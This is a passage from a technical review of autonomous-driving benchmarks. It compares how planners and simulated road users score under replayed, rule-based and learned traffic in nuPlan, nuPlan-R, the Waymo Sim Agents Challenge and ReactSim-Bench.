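| PDM-Closed (rule-based) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| Recorded human drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

The planner with the best open-loop score, PDM-Open, receives no information about other road users. Its small neural network extrapolates from the centre line of the lane and the car's own recent motion. This is enough to predict where a human driver will be in eight seconds, since people mostly stay in their lane, but in closed loop the planner's small errors add up and the car can leave the road. The Intelligent Driver Model does poorly in open loop but well in closed loop. In one scene it took a different lane from the human driver, which lowered its open-loop score even though it drove there without trouble.

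Dauner and colleagues built PDM-Closed on the same car-following rule. At each step it generates 15 candidate paths by combining five target speeds with three positions in the lane. It predicts that every other road user will keep its current speed and direction, simulates each candidate for four seconds, and chooses the one with the best score on measures similar to nuPlan's. If even that path leads to a collision within two seconds, it makes an emergency stop.

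A hybrid version won the 2023 nuPlan challenge, which averaged scores from the three tests. Its neural network corrects only the part of the planned path more than two seconds ahead, a part that nuPlan's controller never uses. The correction doubled the open-loop score from 42 to 84 without changing how the car drove, which shows that the score measures something other than driving.

The ranking is now mostly out of date because learned planners have improved. *CaRL* (2025) reports one trained by trial and error in simulation that scores 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in rule-based traffic. Planners trained by imitation scored 85 to 90 in replayed traffic but struggled to adapt to the rule-based cars.

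The last row of the table is more relevant to reactive testing. It shows how the human driver's recorded path scores when the simulator runs it as if it were a planner. The path loses six points in replayed traffic, partly because nuPlan's controller sometimes drifts off it. It loses another 14 points in rule-based traffic, where the problem of log replay is reversed and the test vehicle is the one that cannot react. If the car ahead pulls away more slowly than it did in reality, the test vehicle hits it.

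So the score of 80 shows that the rule-based cars do not do what the real ones did, not that people drive worse than PDM-Closed. Dauner and colleagues described replayed cars as too aggressive, since they ignore the test vehicle, and rule-based cars as unrealistically passive.

### Learned cars for the closest interactions

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the rule-based cars with learned ones in *nuPlan-R*. They use a diffusion model, a neural network that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible set of movements remains. Their model sets a separate noise level for each vehicle at each moment, from nearly zero for the past, which has already happened, to mostly noise for the future. When the test vehicle does something new, its actual position replaces the predicted one, and the model predicts the other vehicles' next movements from there.

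A learned model controls only the vehicles that interact most with the test vehicle, as scored by distance, difference in speed and difference in direction. The rest follow the log. This saves computing time and limits the errors that build up when a model controls a whole scene, but it also means that only the selected vehicles can react. A car following directly behind at the same speed earns points only for being close, although it would have to respond first if the test vehicle braked.

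On some measures, the learned cars resemble real traffic much more closely than the rule-based ones do. Peng and colleagues compared the distribution of time before a possible collision in each kind of simulated traffic with the distribution in the recordings. The distance from the recordings, where zero means identical, was 0.0615 for the rule-based cars and 0.0149 for the learned cars. The rule-based cars generally left themselves more time than real drivers, but they could also fail to adapt to other vehicles. At one junction, a rule-based car kept to the centre of its lane and cut into the test vehicle's path, whereas the learned car adjusted its turn.

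The human driver's recorded path is a simple check on all of this. nuPlan-R uses two sets of scenes. Test14-Random is a general sample, and Test14-Hard concentrates on rare and difficult situations. The scores for replayed traffic come from *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), which introduced the learned planner PlanTF.

| Recorded human drive | Replayed cars | Rule-based cars | Learned cars |
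|---|---|---|---|
| Test14-Random | 94.03 | 75.86 | 94.25 |
| Test14-Hard | 85.96 | 68.80 | 85.85 |

The 18-point fall among rule-based cars on Test14-Random is equivalent to nearly one scene in five going from full marks to zero. Among learned cars, the recorded drive scores about as well as it did in the original traffic, which is good evidence that learned cars behave roughly like the real drivers when the test vehicle drives as it did in the recording.

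Fully replayed traffic gets the same scores without reacting at all, so the scores are not evidence that the learned vehicles react well when the test vehicle departs from the recording. The model also receives a goal for each learned vehicle. These goals probably come from the log, in which case they pull the traffic back toward the recording. In Peng and colleagues' traffic tests, the test vehicle's collision rate was 1.45% with learned cars, 1.53% with replayed cars and 2.33% with rule-based ones. If the learned cars often moved out of the way, the difference from replay should be larger, unless the planner rarely left the recorded path. Five illustrated scenes do show the learned cars adjusting to the test vehicle. A harder check would force the test vehicle off its recorded course, as Bergamini and colleagues did when they placed a stationary car in front of a simulated driver.

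### Why the ranking changes

The planners themselves respond to the change of traffic in different ways. Peng and colleagues found the largest differences on Test14-Hard:

| Planner | Type | Rule-based cars | Learned cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| IDM | Rule-based | 62.26 | 57.49 |
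| PlanTF | Learned | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| UrbanDriver | Learned | 49.06 | 55.71 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 42.80 | 46.13 |

PDM-Closed beats PlanTF by almost 15 points among rule-based cars and loses to it by six among learned ones. On Test14-Random the scores change in the same direction, but PDM-Closed drops only one point, from 91.64 to 90.62, and stays first. The choice of simulator would change which planner a team picks for difficult scenes, but not for ordinary traffic.

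Part of the explanation is that rule-based planners lose an advantage they have in rule-based traffic. Karnchanachari and colleagues had already warned that the IDM planner might benefit unfairly from traffic that follows nearly the same rule. PDM-Closed has a similar advantage because it predicts that everyone will keep their speed and direction, which works well when other cars stay centered in their lanes and adjust their speed smoothly. The prediction fails when a car controlled by a learned model moves sideways or cuts in.

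Imitation planners have the opposite problem. They learned from recordings of human traffic, and rule-based cars create situations that were rare or absent in those recordings. PlanTF's scores fit this explanation. On Test14-Hard, its developers measured 72.68 in replayed traffic and 61.7 among rule-based cars. Its score among learned cars, 73.41, is close to the replayed figure. Much of its apparent improvement in nuPlan-R may therefore come from traffic that resembles its training data.

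The new ranking also does not mean that PlanTF is safer. *nuPlan-R* reports that PDM-Closed avoids a score of zero on Test14-Hard slightly more often, in 80.9% of scenes against PlanTF's 79.4%. In the scenes where each planner avoids zero, PDM-Closed's average score works out at about 83 and PlanTF's at about 92. PlanTF is ahead because it does better on measures such as progress, comfort and distance from danger, and a company that cares mainly about crashes might still prefer PDM-Closed.

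Another possible cause is the scoring. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) argue that some benchmarks reward resemblance to the recorded human as if it were good driving. They tested a rule-based planner on 150 scenes from a different dataset. The planner did about as well on average as the recorded human on 16 safety and traffic rules that do not depend on the log, but was 10.1 percentage points worse on two measures tied to the log.

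They suggest that this partly explains the changed rankings on nuPlan, because traffic that reacts more makes the human's path harder to follow. But the nuPlan-R results fit this explanation poorly, since the recorded path does much better among the learned cars than among the rule-based ones and so became easier to follow. nuPlan's closed-loop score also uses the human drive mainly to measure progress along the route, which does not require the planner to take the same path.

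### Does learned traffic favour planners trained on the same data?

The learned traffic in nuPlan-R may favour imitation planners, and the benchmark cannot rule this out. Peng and colleagues call it fairer because rule-based planners no longer benefit from simple traffic. But imitation planners trained on nuPlan have probably learned from driving similar to that of the simulated cars, and Diffusion-Planner, which comes first on Test14-Hard, uses the same kind of diffusion network as those cars. Shared training can also produce shared mistakes. In Bergamini and colleagues' test, the planner and the simulated cars around it had both learned to wait for someone else to move. *Plan-R1* (2025) gives another example of a copied fault, in which two imitation planners, including Diffusion-Planner, sped in a scene where the recorded human had sped.

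There are two reasons to be cautious about this objection. RasterModel is also an imitation planner, yet it scores lower among learned cars on both sets of scenes, so training on human driving does not guarantee a benefit. Some of the advantage may also be deserved, because a planner that has learned human drivers' habits should do better among them on real roads. The advantage is unfair only where the simulated cars repeat peculiarities of the dataset or the network that real drivers don't have.

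Training the traffic model and the planner on different cities would help to separate the two. Where the training data comes from can matter a lot. Karnchanachari and colleagues trained a version of UrbanDriver only on Las Vegas, where it scored 0.57 in reactive traffic. It scored 0.50 in Boston, 0.32 in Pittsburgh and 0.18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left. If PlanTF kept its lead over PDM-Closed in traffic learned from a city absent from its training data, there would be a much stronger case that it handles people better.

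According to Hajieghrary and colleagues, Hagedorn and colleagues (2025) also replaced nuPlan's rule-based cars with learned ones and found that the rule-based cars had made planners look too good. With the learned cars, scores fell by different amounts and the ranking changed. In nuPlan-R, however, four of the five learned planners scored higher than they had with rule-based cars. The choice of traffic changed the ranking in both studies, but their results differ on whether rule-based cars make the test too easy or, for some planners, too hard. *Driving is a Game* (2025) sensibly tests its planner in replayed, rule-based and learned traffic, which at least shows whether a result depends on one of them.

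### Errors in the recorded tracks

Replayed traffic is not a perfect record of what happened either. Peng and colleagues measured how often vehicles left the drivable area or collided with one another on Test14-Hard:

| Traffic | Off the road | Collisions among other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 4.36% | 0.40% |
| Rule-based | 0.0% | 0.17% |
| Learned (nuPlan-R) | 4.79% | 0.44% |

Most of the replayed vehicles' collisions must be boxes that overlap because the recorded positions or sizes are slightly wrong. These vehicles move exactly as they did in the log, and real cars are very unlikely to have collided at such a rate. The off-road figure is harder to interpret, since real drivers use driveways and verges that a map may not count as drivable. The rule-based cars score zero because the simulator keeps them on the centre line. The learned cars' 4.79% is only 0.43 points above the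 recordings, although it looks bad next to that zero.

The errors arise because the other vehicles' positions are estimates from laser data, not direct measurements. A neural network finds objects in the data and draws a box around each, tracking software links the boxes over time, and another network refines the vehicle boxes using the whole track. Karnchanachari and colleagues checked this process against scenes labelled by hand, scoring the final vehicle boxes out of 100 on a measure that combines missed and false detections. The score was 87.5 when a box counted as correct if its overlap with the hand-labelled box made up at least 70% of the area the two covered together, and 33.4 when the overlap had to be at least 90%.

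For a car 1.9 m wide, the looser standard allows a sideways error of up to about 34 cm, and the stricter one up to 10 cm. Two cars that passed half a metre apart can therefore touch in the log if each box is off by 25 cm toward the other.

The network also often drew boxes facing backwards, so the software corrects them by majority vote over neighbouring moments. The tracker sometimes confuses two objects or gives one object a new identity. This happened 2,129 times in the test scenes, compared with 9,779 for a simpler tracker of the kind that runs in a car. A small number of pedestrians and cyclists move at impossible speeds, probably because of such errors.

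The traffic light data are even less reliable. nuPlan infers each light's colour from the vehicles, marking it green if cars are crossing and red if they are waiting or slowing down. On about 1,000 frames labelled by people, the inferred colour was right 68.7% of the time, compared with 66.4% for a camera-based detector. The method is least accurate when the light changes, because drivers take a moment to respond. A planner that obeys the recorded lights may therefore stop for a light that was green.

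Small errors in the bounding boxes seem to have little effect on average scores. Karnchanachari and colleagues added noise to the detected objects to match the difference between their processed tracks and what a car perceives while driving, and UrbanDriver's score fell from 0.67 to 0.64. But a few false collisions can go unnoticed in an average, so anyone who uses replay to look for rare crashes has to check whether each one began with a misplaced box.

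Dauner and colleagues noticed that when a planner drives faster than the human did, objects suddenly appear in front of it. Better labels would not help, because the recording car had not yet come close enough to detect these objects and the log has no earlier positions to replay.

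## Learned road users: the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge and ReactSim-Bench

The learned cars in nuPlan-R changed the ranking of planners, so the quality of the simulated drivers matters. Two public benchmarks now measure it. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge scores how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. ReactSim-Bench tests whether simulated drivers avoid a test vehicle that leaves its recorded path. The two benchmarks do not always rank the same models highest.

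### Learning to drive from recordings

Most learned road users imitate people. Developers cut each recorded drive into pairs of a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the person took in it, then train a neural network $\pi_\theta$ to reproduce the actions. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe the simplest version, behaviour cloning, as minimising

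$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ penalises the difference between the network's action and the human one.

A simple penalty such as squared error produces bad predictions when people do different things in the same situation. If half the drivers at a fork go left and half go right, the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the two paths, which leads into the barrier between the roads.

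Next-token prediction, the method behind language models, avoids this problem. Instead of words, the tokens are short movements, called motion tokens, such as a slight left turn at constant speed. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token, and the simulator samples one from these probabilities and moves the road user to match. The penalty is now $-\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, which is lowest on average when left and right each get a probability of one half. *SMART* (2024) presents a widely used model of this type that needs less than 10 milliseconds per step on average, fast enough to run alongside a planner.

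Small errors accumulate because the network's own output becomes part of its input. If a simulated car travelling at 15 m/s turns 0.1° too far to the left every tenth of a second, after eight seconds its heading is 8° off and it is about 8.5 metres to the left of where it should be. Long before that, it will be straddling a lane line, a position that human drivers rarely get into. The network's training data therefore contains few examples of recovering from it, so the next predictions are likely to be worse.

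Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, measured this effect at a busy junction in Frankfurt. Their model drove the test vehicle, but it predicts movement in much the same way as a model for other traffic. They first trained it only on recorded situations. It collided in 1.43% of runs when it planned once for six seconds, and in 14.04% when it made a new plan every half second from the position it had reached. They then trained a version on its own rollouts, so that it had to return to the human driver's path after its own mistakes. That version collided in 5.81% of the runs with half-second replanning. CAT-K, a refinement of SMART, also uses training on the model's own rollouts.

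More training cannot supply information that the log leaves out. A driver may slow down at a blind corner because a wall blocks the view, but a log of tracked boxes doesn't include the wall. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) therefore gives the simulator lidar data as well. One network predicts which parts of the space around the car will be occupied, and a diffusion model uses that forecast to move the road users. In the nuPlan scenes with the most hidden road users, the simulated traffic had a collision rate of 14.63%, compared with 58.01% for a diffusion model that had only the recorded tracks and the map.

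### Learning by driving among copies

In self-play, agents learn by trial and error instead of from recorded actions. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) put up to 64 copies of one small network into scenes from Waymo's public driving dataset. Each copy starts where a real road user started and has to come within two metres of where that person was at the end of the nine-second recording. It gains 1 point for arriving and loses 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. It can see for 50 metres, has no memory of earlier moments, and chooses among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering.

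The copies crash all the time at first, but almost never after a day of training on one graphics processor. In 10,000 scenes held out from training, 99.81% of the road users reached their goal, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road.

Cornelisse and colleagues wanted simulated drivers that testers can rely on. They report that the two best entries in the 2024 Waymo challenge, both trained by imitation, produced collisions in 5–6% of scenes and vehicles leaving the road in 6–12%, though the people in the recordings hardly ever crashed or left the road. When a planner is tested with such agents, an engineer has to examine each crash to find out whether the planner or the simulator caused it.

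The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because 0.44% is the average share of road users in a scene that collide, while 5–6% is a share of scenes. With ten controlled road users per scene and two in every collision, 0.44% would mean a collision in about 2% of scenes. The simulator also removes each copy when it reaches its goal, which leaves fewer for the rest to hit.

The larger problem is that nothing in the reward reflects how people drive, so a copy loses no reward for passing within a few centimetres of another car. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports the effect on Waymo's realism score, which runs from 0 to 1. Pure self-play scored 0.68 overall and only 0.22 on the part that covers speed and acceleration. A version that used a little human data to stay closer to human driving scored 0.725. A small SMART model trained on 52 days of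 human driving scored 0.755, even though it collided more often and completed its task less often than the self-play drivers.

Cornelisse and colleagues' simulated drivers also encountered only copies of themselves, both in training and in the main test. Two copies can develop a habit that no human driver shares for deciding who goes first at a junction, and testing them only with each other would not reveal the mismatch.

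### What entrants to the Waymo challenge have to produce

*The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) introduces the first public competition for simulated road users. Entrants get a map and about one second of recorded tracks, and must simulate 32 different versions of the next eight seconds. Each version gives the positions of up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians ten times a second. The test set has 44,920 scenes, and Waymo keeps the real continuations secret.

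The challenge requires 32 versions because a log shows only one of many possible outcomes. Montali and colleagues use them to estimate how probable the simulator made the recorded behaviour. Measuring distance from the recorded path would penalise plausible alternatives, as nuPlan's open-loop test does. Collision counts alone would not be enough, since a simulator can avoid all collisions by keeping all road users stationary.

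The rules exclude models that predict all eight seconds at once, because their road users cannot respond to anything that happens during that time. Entrants must also compute the test vehicle's next position separately from everyone else's, basing both only on the scene so far. Waymo requires this so that the traffic model could, in principle, run with a new release of the driving software.

### The realism score, one feature at a time

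Take the speed of one car. Over 32 versions and 80 steps the simulator produces 2,560 values. *SceneDiffuser* (2024), a paper on another traffic simulator, goes through the calculation and pools all these values into one histogram for that car. (The challenge page, Waymo's *Sim Agents*, describes a histogram at each step. The principle is the same.)

Suppose half of the simulated speeds lie between 8 and 10 m/s, three eighths between 10 and 12 m/s, and one eighth between 0 and 2 m/s, because in a few versions the car stops for a pedestrian. Now take three moments from the log, at which the real car drove at 9 m/s, 9 m/s and 1 m/s. The histogram gives these speeds probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.125. The car's score for speed is

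$$m = \exp\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3}\log \hat{p}(f_t)\right) = (0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.125)^{1/3} \approx 0.315,$$

where $f_t$ is the logged speed and $\hat{p}$ its share of the histogram. If the simulated car had never stopped, the third probability would have been zero and so would the whole score, unless the evaluator adds a little to the empty bins.

According to *ECoSim* (2026), the evaluator averages the result over the scored road users in a scene, then takes a weighted average over all features and scenes. The other motion features are acceleration, turning rate and the change in turning rate. The three interaction features are whether the road user collides, its distance from the nearest object, and the time left before a collision at constant speed. The map features are whether it leaves the road, its distance from the road's edge and, since 2025, whether it runs a red light.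 The scores that Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list for leading models are consistent with weights of about 20% for motion, 45% for interactions and 35% for the map.

Even a perfect simulator would score well below 1. If real drivers at a fork go left and right equally often, a simulator that reproduces this exactly gives a probability of one half to whichever way the recorded driver went. A motion score of 0.49 therefore does not mean that half the movements are wrong.

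The score also penalises rare crashes only lightly. If a simulated car collides in two of the 32 versions and the real car did not collide, the histogram gives the correct outcome a probability of 30/32, or 0.94. The car loses 0.06 on one feature out of ten, but a false collision in one of every 16 runs would be a serious nuisance to someone using the simulator to look for crashes. The small penalty helps explain how models with the collision rates that Cornelisse and colleagues criticise could rank first.

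Only some road users count toward the result. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) notes that the official evaluation favours those that the recording car tracked for long enough, so a simulator could handle a briefly visible pedestrian badly with little effect on its score.

### The 2025 edition and its leading scores

In 2025, Waymo added the red-light feature to the score and restricted time to collision to vehicles. Earlier revisions had changed how the evaluator detects collisions and estimates speed, so results from different years are not comparable. The winner of the first challenge, described in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023), scored 0.5168. SMART's developers reported 0.7614 in 2024, and the same model scores 0.7814 in comparisons under the 2025 rules. *TerraZero* (2026), which presents a self-play simulator, reports results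 under both the 2023 and the 2024 rules because competing systems used different rules.

These are the leading scores under the 2025 rules, as Pourkeshavarz and colleagues list them:

| Model | Overall | Motion | Interactions | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld | 0.7865 | 0.4931 | 0.8143 | 0.9185 |
| DecompGAIL | 0.7864 | 0.4919 | 0.8152 | 0.9176 |
| SMART-R1 | 0.7858 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 |
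| RLFTSim | 0.7857 | 0.4927 | 0.8129 | 0.9183 |
| TrajTok | 0.7852 | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 |
| CAT-K | 0.7846 | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 |
| SMART | 0.7814 | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 |

The top scores are now too close to guide a choice. AutoWorld leads by 0.0001, but *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) lists SMART-R1 at 0.7855, 0.0003 below the figure in the table, and that discrepancy is larger than AutoWorld's lead. Some developers now also train on the score itself. *RLFTSim* (2026) describes a model that first learns by imitation and then receives a reward based on the realism score of its rollouts. Training on the score makes a high score weaker evidence of qualities that the score does not measure.

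Controllability is one such quality, since a tester may want an aggressive driver in one run and a hesitant one in the next. The model in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* can be adjusted in this way but scores only 0.7145. It falls behind mainly on avoiding collisions and staying on the road, which the paper attributes to errors that build up over the eight seconds.

### A test vehicle that the model does not control

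In ReactSim-Bench, Zhang and colleagues object that the Waymo challenge leaves out the situation for which testers need reactive traffic. In the notation used earlier, a real test has a planner $p$ for the test vehicle and a separate simulator $q$ for everyone else. In the challenge the entrant's model moves them all:

$$(x_{t+1},\, y_{t+1}) = q(M, h_t).$$

The same model drives the test vehicle and the simulated traffic, so if it predicts that the test vehicle will yield, the test vehicle generally will. The simulated traffic never has to respond to a vehicle driven by a different model.

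Waymo requires the moves of the test vehicle and the other road users to be calculated separately, which partly answers this objection because the two models cannot coordinate within a step. But the entrant supplies both models and may build them from the same network and data. Waymo also scores the simulated test vehicle on how closely it resembles the log. Each model therefore interacts with familiar driving behavior, much as copies do in self-play.

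Zhang and colleagues therefore took control of the test vehicle away from the model and made the vehicle follow a path that differs from the recording. They chose nuPlan scenes with other vehicles close by and ran Diffusion-Planner, one of the learned planners from the nuPlan comparisons, 16 times on each. They removed the planner's route instructions and increased its randomness so that it would turn off, change lanes or speed up where the human driver had not.

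Rules then discarded paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, required movements that a car cannot make, hardly affected anyone, or drove the test vehicle into a stationary or slow car. People checked the remaining paths in a viewing tool and kept at most one per scene, and only if the other drivers could reasonably avoid the conflict.

This produced 2,636 eight-second scenes. In 937, the test vehicle follows roughly the recorded path at a different speed, in 900 it is further to one side, and in 799 it goes in another direction. Replay is nearly useless in these scenes. When the researchers replayed the recorded traffic around the new paths, the test vehicle collided with another road user in 83.46% of scenes and came within half a second of a collision in 98.14%.

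The main measure is the average number of simulated vehicles per scene that collide with the test vehicle and are at fault. A simulated vehicle counts as at fault if its front bumper hits the test vehicle, if the test vehicle was stationary, or if the simulated vehicle had already left the road. It does not count if it was stationary or if the test vehicle hit it from behind. The rule seems to miss some faults, such as when a simulated vehicle pulls out across the test vehicle's path and gets hit in the side.

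The researchers retrained six models on nuPlan data and tested each twice, once with the model controlling every road user and once with the test vehicle following the new path.

| Traffic | Average position error (m), model controls everyone | At-fault collisions, model controls everyone | At-fault collisions, deviating test vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-K | 0.80 | 0.0095 | 0.1426 |
| SMART | 0.80 | 0.0125 | 0.1419 |
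| TrajTok | 0.83 | 0.0099 | 0.1407 |
| VBD | 1.16 | 0.0819 | 0.2276 |
| CTG | 1.94 | 0.2527 | 0.6195 |
| MTR | 2.55 | 0.0781 | 0.1457 |
| Log replay | – | – | 0.9829 |

SMART causes one collision in 80 scenes when it controls all the road users, and one in seven when it controls only some of them. Even then, it avoids most of the collisions that replay produces. Learned traffic therefore does react, but much less reliably than tests where one model controls everyone would suggest.

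The rise from 0.0125 to 0.1419 has two causes that the comparison does not separate. SMART does not control the test vehicle, and that vehicle drives into a conflict that the researchers selected. When SMART controls every road user in the same scenes, nothing requires it to create that conflict. A third run, in which a vehicle outside SMART's control repeated the recorded path, would show how much of the rise comes from the loss of control alone.

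### Realistic traffic that reacts badly

MTR is the clearest case of a mismatch between realism and reaction. The researchers used this motion-prediction model as a simulator with little adaptation, and its simulated road users end up furthest from their recorded positions. It also scores lower than CTG on the motion part of Waymo's measure (0.2379 against 0.2721), yet CTG causes more than four times as many at-fault collisions with the deviating vehicle.

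The researchers' second example is much weaker. CAT-K is slightly more realistic than SMART and collides slightly more often, but the difference between their collision rates, 0.1426 and 0.1419, amounts to about two collisions in 2,636 scenes. The three most realistic models also have the fewest collisions. Realism seems to help, but a tester cannot infer from a high realism score that a model will react well.

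The reason is probably the training data. In a log, everyone's movements already fit together, so a network can predict the next movement well by continuing the pattern. The logs seldom include a car that suddenly does something out of place. In one illustrated scene, the test vehicle comes off a ramp earlier than it did in the recording, and the car behind has to make room. TrajTok's driver brakes in time and CAT-K's brakes too little, while CTG's carries on almost as in the log and hits the test vehicle. None of these models had access to the rest of the log during the test, so CTG's driver presumably did what would have been normal if the test vehicle had waited.

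Some vehicles may have avoided collisions by moving in ways a real car can't. Zhang and colleagues checked how often vehicles accelerated or braked at more than 6 m/s², or turned more tightly than a car can. SMART's vehicles broke the acceleration limit in 9.74% of steps and TrajTok's in 3.23%. MTR's broke the steering limit in 14.29% of steps, which casts some doubt on its low collision count. Replayed cars also broke the steering limit, in 2.51% of steps, most likely because of noise in the recorded tracks. VBD's vehicles rarely broke either limit but collided more often than SMART's.

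### How often the simulated drivers look again

Learned models usually predict several steps at once and carry out part of that plan before replanning. They cannot respond to anything new until they replan, so the replanning interval works somewhat like a reaction time.

In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 15 m/s, 24 metres apart, the following driver could take up to 1.6 seconds to react and still stop in time. Suppose a model drove the following car and made a new plan every two seconds. If the car in front braked just after the model had made a plan, the following car would not respond for almost two seconds and would hit it, however well the model had learned to brake. With a new plan every half second, the delay would be at most half a second.

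The ReactSim-Bench results mostly fit this reasoning. The figures in the table come from models that replan twice a second. More frequent replanning generally reduced collisions, but not for every model, because each new plan also starts from the errors of the previous one.

The Waymo challenge, by contrast, rewards infrequent replanning. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier work found the best realism scores when models replanned less than once every two seconds. When a model controls every road user, it has few surprises to respond to, and frequent replanning mostly adds errors. Montali and colleagues originally required an update ten times a second. Zhang and colleagues give the minimum as once a second, and AutoWorld replans at that rate. A developer tuning a model for the leaderboard would choose the slowest rate allowed, which suits traffic that has to react to a new planner poorly.

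### Selected conflicts and no human answer

ReactSim-Bench uses scenes selected for close neighbours and paths that force those neighbours to act, so its collision counts do not estimate how often a simulated driver would fail in ordinary traffic. A planner that drives much like the recorded human would rarely cause such conflicts. The counts are useful for comparing simulators in difficult moments and for showing that a simulator needs to be checked in those moments.

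The benchmark also has no record of what people would have done, because the real drivers never met the deviating car. An annotator judged that they could have avoided it, but some of them might have been looking elsewhere or might have expected the other car to give way. The ideal count is therefore unknown, but probably not zero. Waymo's Reference Driver could provide an estimate for an attentive person, though not for the full range of drivers.

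For the same reason, the benchmark cannot detect simulated drivers that are too cautious. A driver that brakes hard whenever another car comes near would score very well on collisions, yet a planner tested among such drivers could force its way into every gap without consequence. Zhang and colleagues do measure off-road driving, wrong-way driving and impossible movements, but none of these would expose excessive caution. They also did not test a rule-based driver such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which Montali and colleagues describe as overly accommodating. Its results would have shown how well simple caution scores on this test.

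Finally, the test vehicle follows a fixed path and does not brake when a simulated car fails to make room, although most planners would. This makes the test repeatable and gives every simulator the same challenge, but it tests only how simulated cars react to the vehicle, not how the vehicle reacts to them. Two drivers could not end up each waiting for the other, as they did in Bergamini and colleagues' experiment.

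### Independent planners in AutoWorld's traffic

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tested two planners on nuPlan, one rule-based and one learned. Each planner drove the test vehicle while AutoWorld controlled the surrounding traffic. They then repeated the test with Nexus, another diffusion-based simulator, in place of AutoWorld.

| Traffic and planner | Collisions with the test vehicle (%) | Collisions among others (%) | Time off the road (%) | Physically feasible motion (%) |
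|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoWorld, rule-based planner | 10.48 | 8.93 | 12.69 | 89.38 |
| AutoWorld, learned planner | 13.05 | 11.32 | 13.25 | 88.05 |
| Nexus, rule-based planner | 34.51 | 22.02 | 17.93 | 81.59 |
| Nexus, learned planner | 38.29 | 27.24 | 21.83 | 74.46 |

AutoWorld is clearly better than Nexus with either planner, and Pourkeshavarz and colleagues conclude that it can respond safely to a test vehicle it does not control. The results hardly support that conclusion. When AutoWorld controlled every road user, its overall collision rate was 8.14% and its vehicles spent 5.93% of the time off the road. With an outside planner controlling the test vehicle, the time off the road more than doubled. A collision rate above 10% with the test vehicle would also hide most of the planner's own faults, and the results do not show which road user was at fault.

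These rates are not comparable with the ReactSim-Bench counts. AutoWorld was tested with planners that could brake for it, in scenes not selected for a forced conflict, and its collision rate includes collisions that the planner may have caused. But in both tests, simulated traffic got worse when another system took over the test vehicle. This happened even to the model with the highest realism score in the table above, which is a good reason to run such a test before using any simulator to judge a planner.

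Testers can also vary the traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests several planners among rule-based cars, SMART's cars, self-play cars and recorded ones. It also includes self-play drivers with an aggressive or a cautious setting. The aggressive ones tend to drive faster and overtake more, but neither type always behaves as intended, so testers still need to check how they drove.

### Mixing replayed and reactive traffic in training

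Developers use simulated traffic to train driving models as well as to test them. A model trained among replayed cars can learn bad habits, such as waiting for a gap because one always opened in the log. Reactive traffic would remove this shortcut but introduce the simulator's own errors.

Yadav and Meisen trained a model for the test vehicle on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, with replayed neighbours, neighbours controlled by a learned model, or about half of each. The learned neighbours responded to the test vehicle but also received a goal from the log, a position that the real road user later reached. The table shows how often the trained model collided during six seconds of driving.

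| Traffic during training | New plan every 2 s | Every 1 s | Every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | 2.38% | 2.24% | 3.08% |
| Reactive | 2.24% | 2.10% | 3.35% |
| Mixed | 2.18% | 2.00% | 3.10% |

At one new plan per second, mixed traffic gave the best result. Its advantage over fully reactive traffic was only 0.10 percentage points, which could be chance, since results varied by about 0.16 points from run to run. Its advantage over replayed traffic was larger and less likely to be chance. At two plans per second, mixed and replayed traffic gave nearly the same result.

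In the first second of driving, the model trained among reactive neighbours had over 23% fewer collisions than the one trained among replayed neighbours, but in the last two seconds it had more. Yadav and Meisen suspect that the reactive neighbours drift or become passive as a rollout goes on, so the model learns to expect little resistance. Replayed neighbours stay as assertive as the recorded drivers were.

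This explanation fits what is known about accumulating errors, but the experiment did not test it directly. If it is correct, better simulated neighbours would need fewer anchors, so the best proportion in this study may not suit another simulator.

All of these collision rates come from tests in replayed traffic. Yadav and Meisen chose replay so that errors in the simulated neighbours would not affect the score. But replayed drivers never react, so a model that had learned to negotiate would get no credit for it, and one that counted on a normal human response would do worse.

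## NAVSIM and pseudo-simulation: short tests that stay close to the recording

Simulated neighbours introduce their own errors, so some researchers use very short tests instead. In a few seconds, the test vehicle cannot get far from its recorded position and other drivers have little time to respond, so the log stays nearly valid. A short test can also use the original camera images. This matters for end-to-end models, which are neural networks that turn sensor data directly into a planned path. nuPlan's simulator cannot run these models because it supplies only tracked objects and a map. Any closed-loop test would also need new images as soon as the car left its recorded course.

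### One recorded moment and a four-second plan

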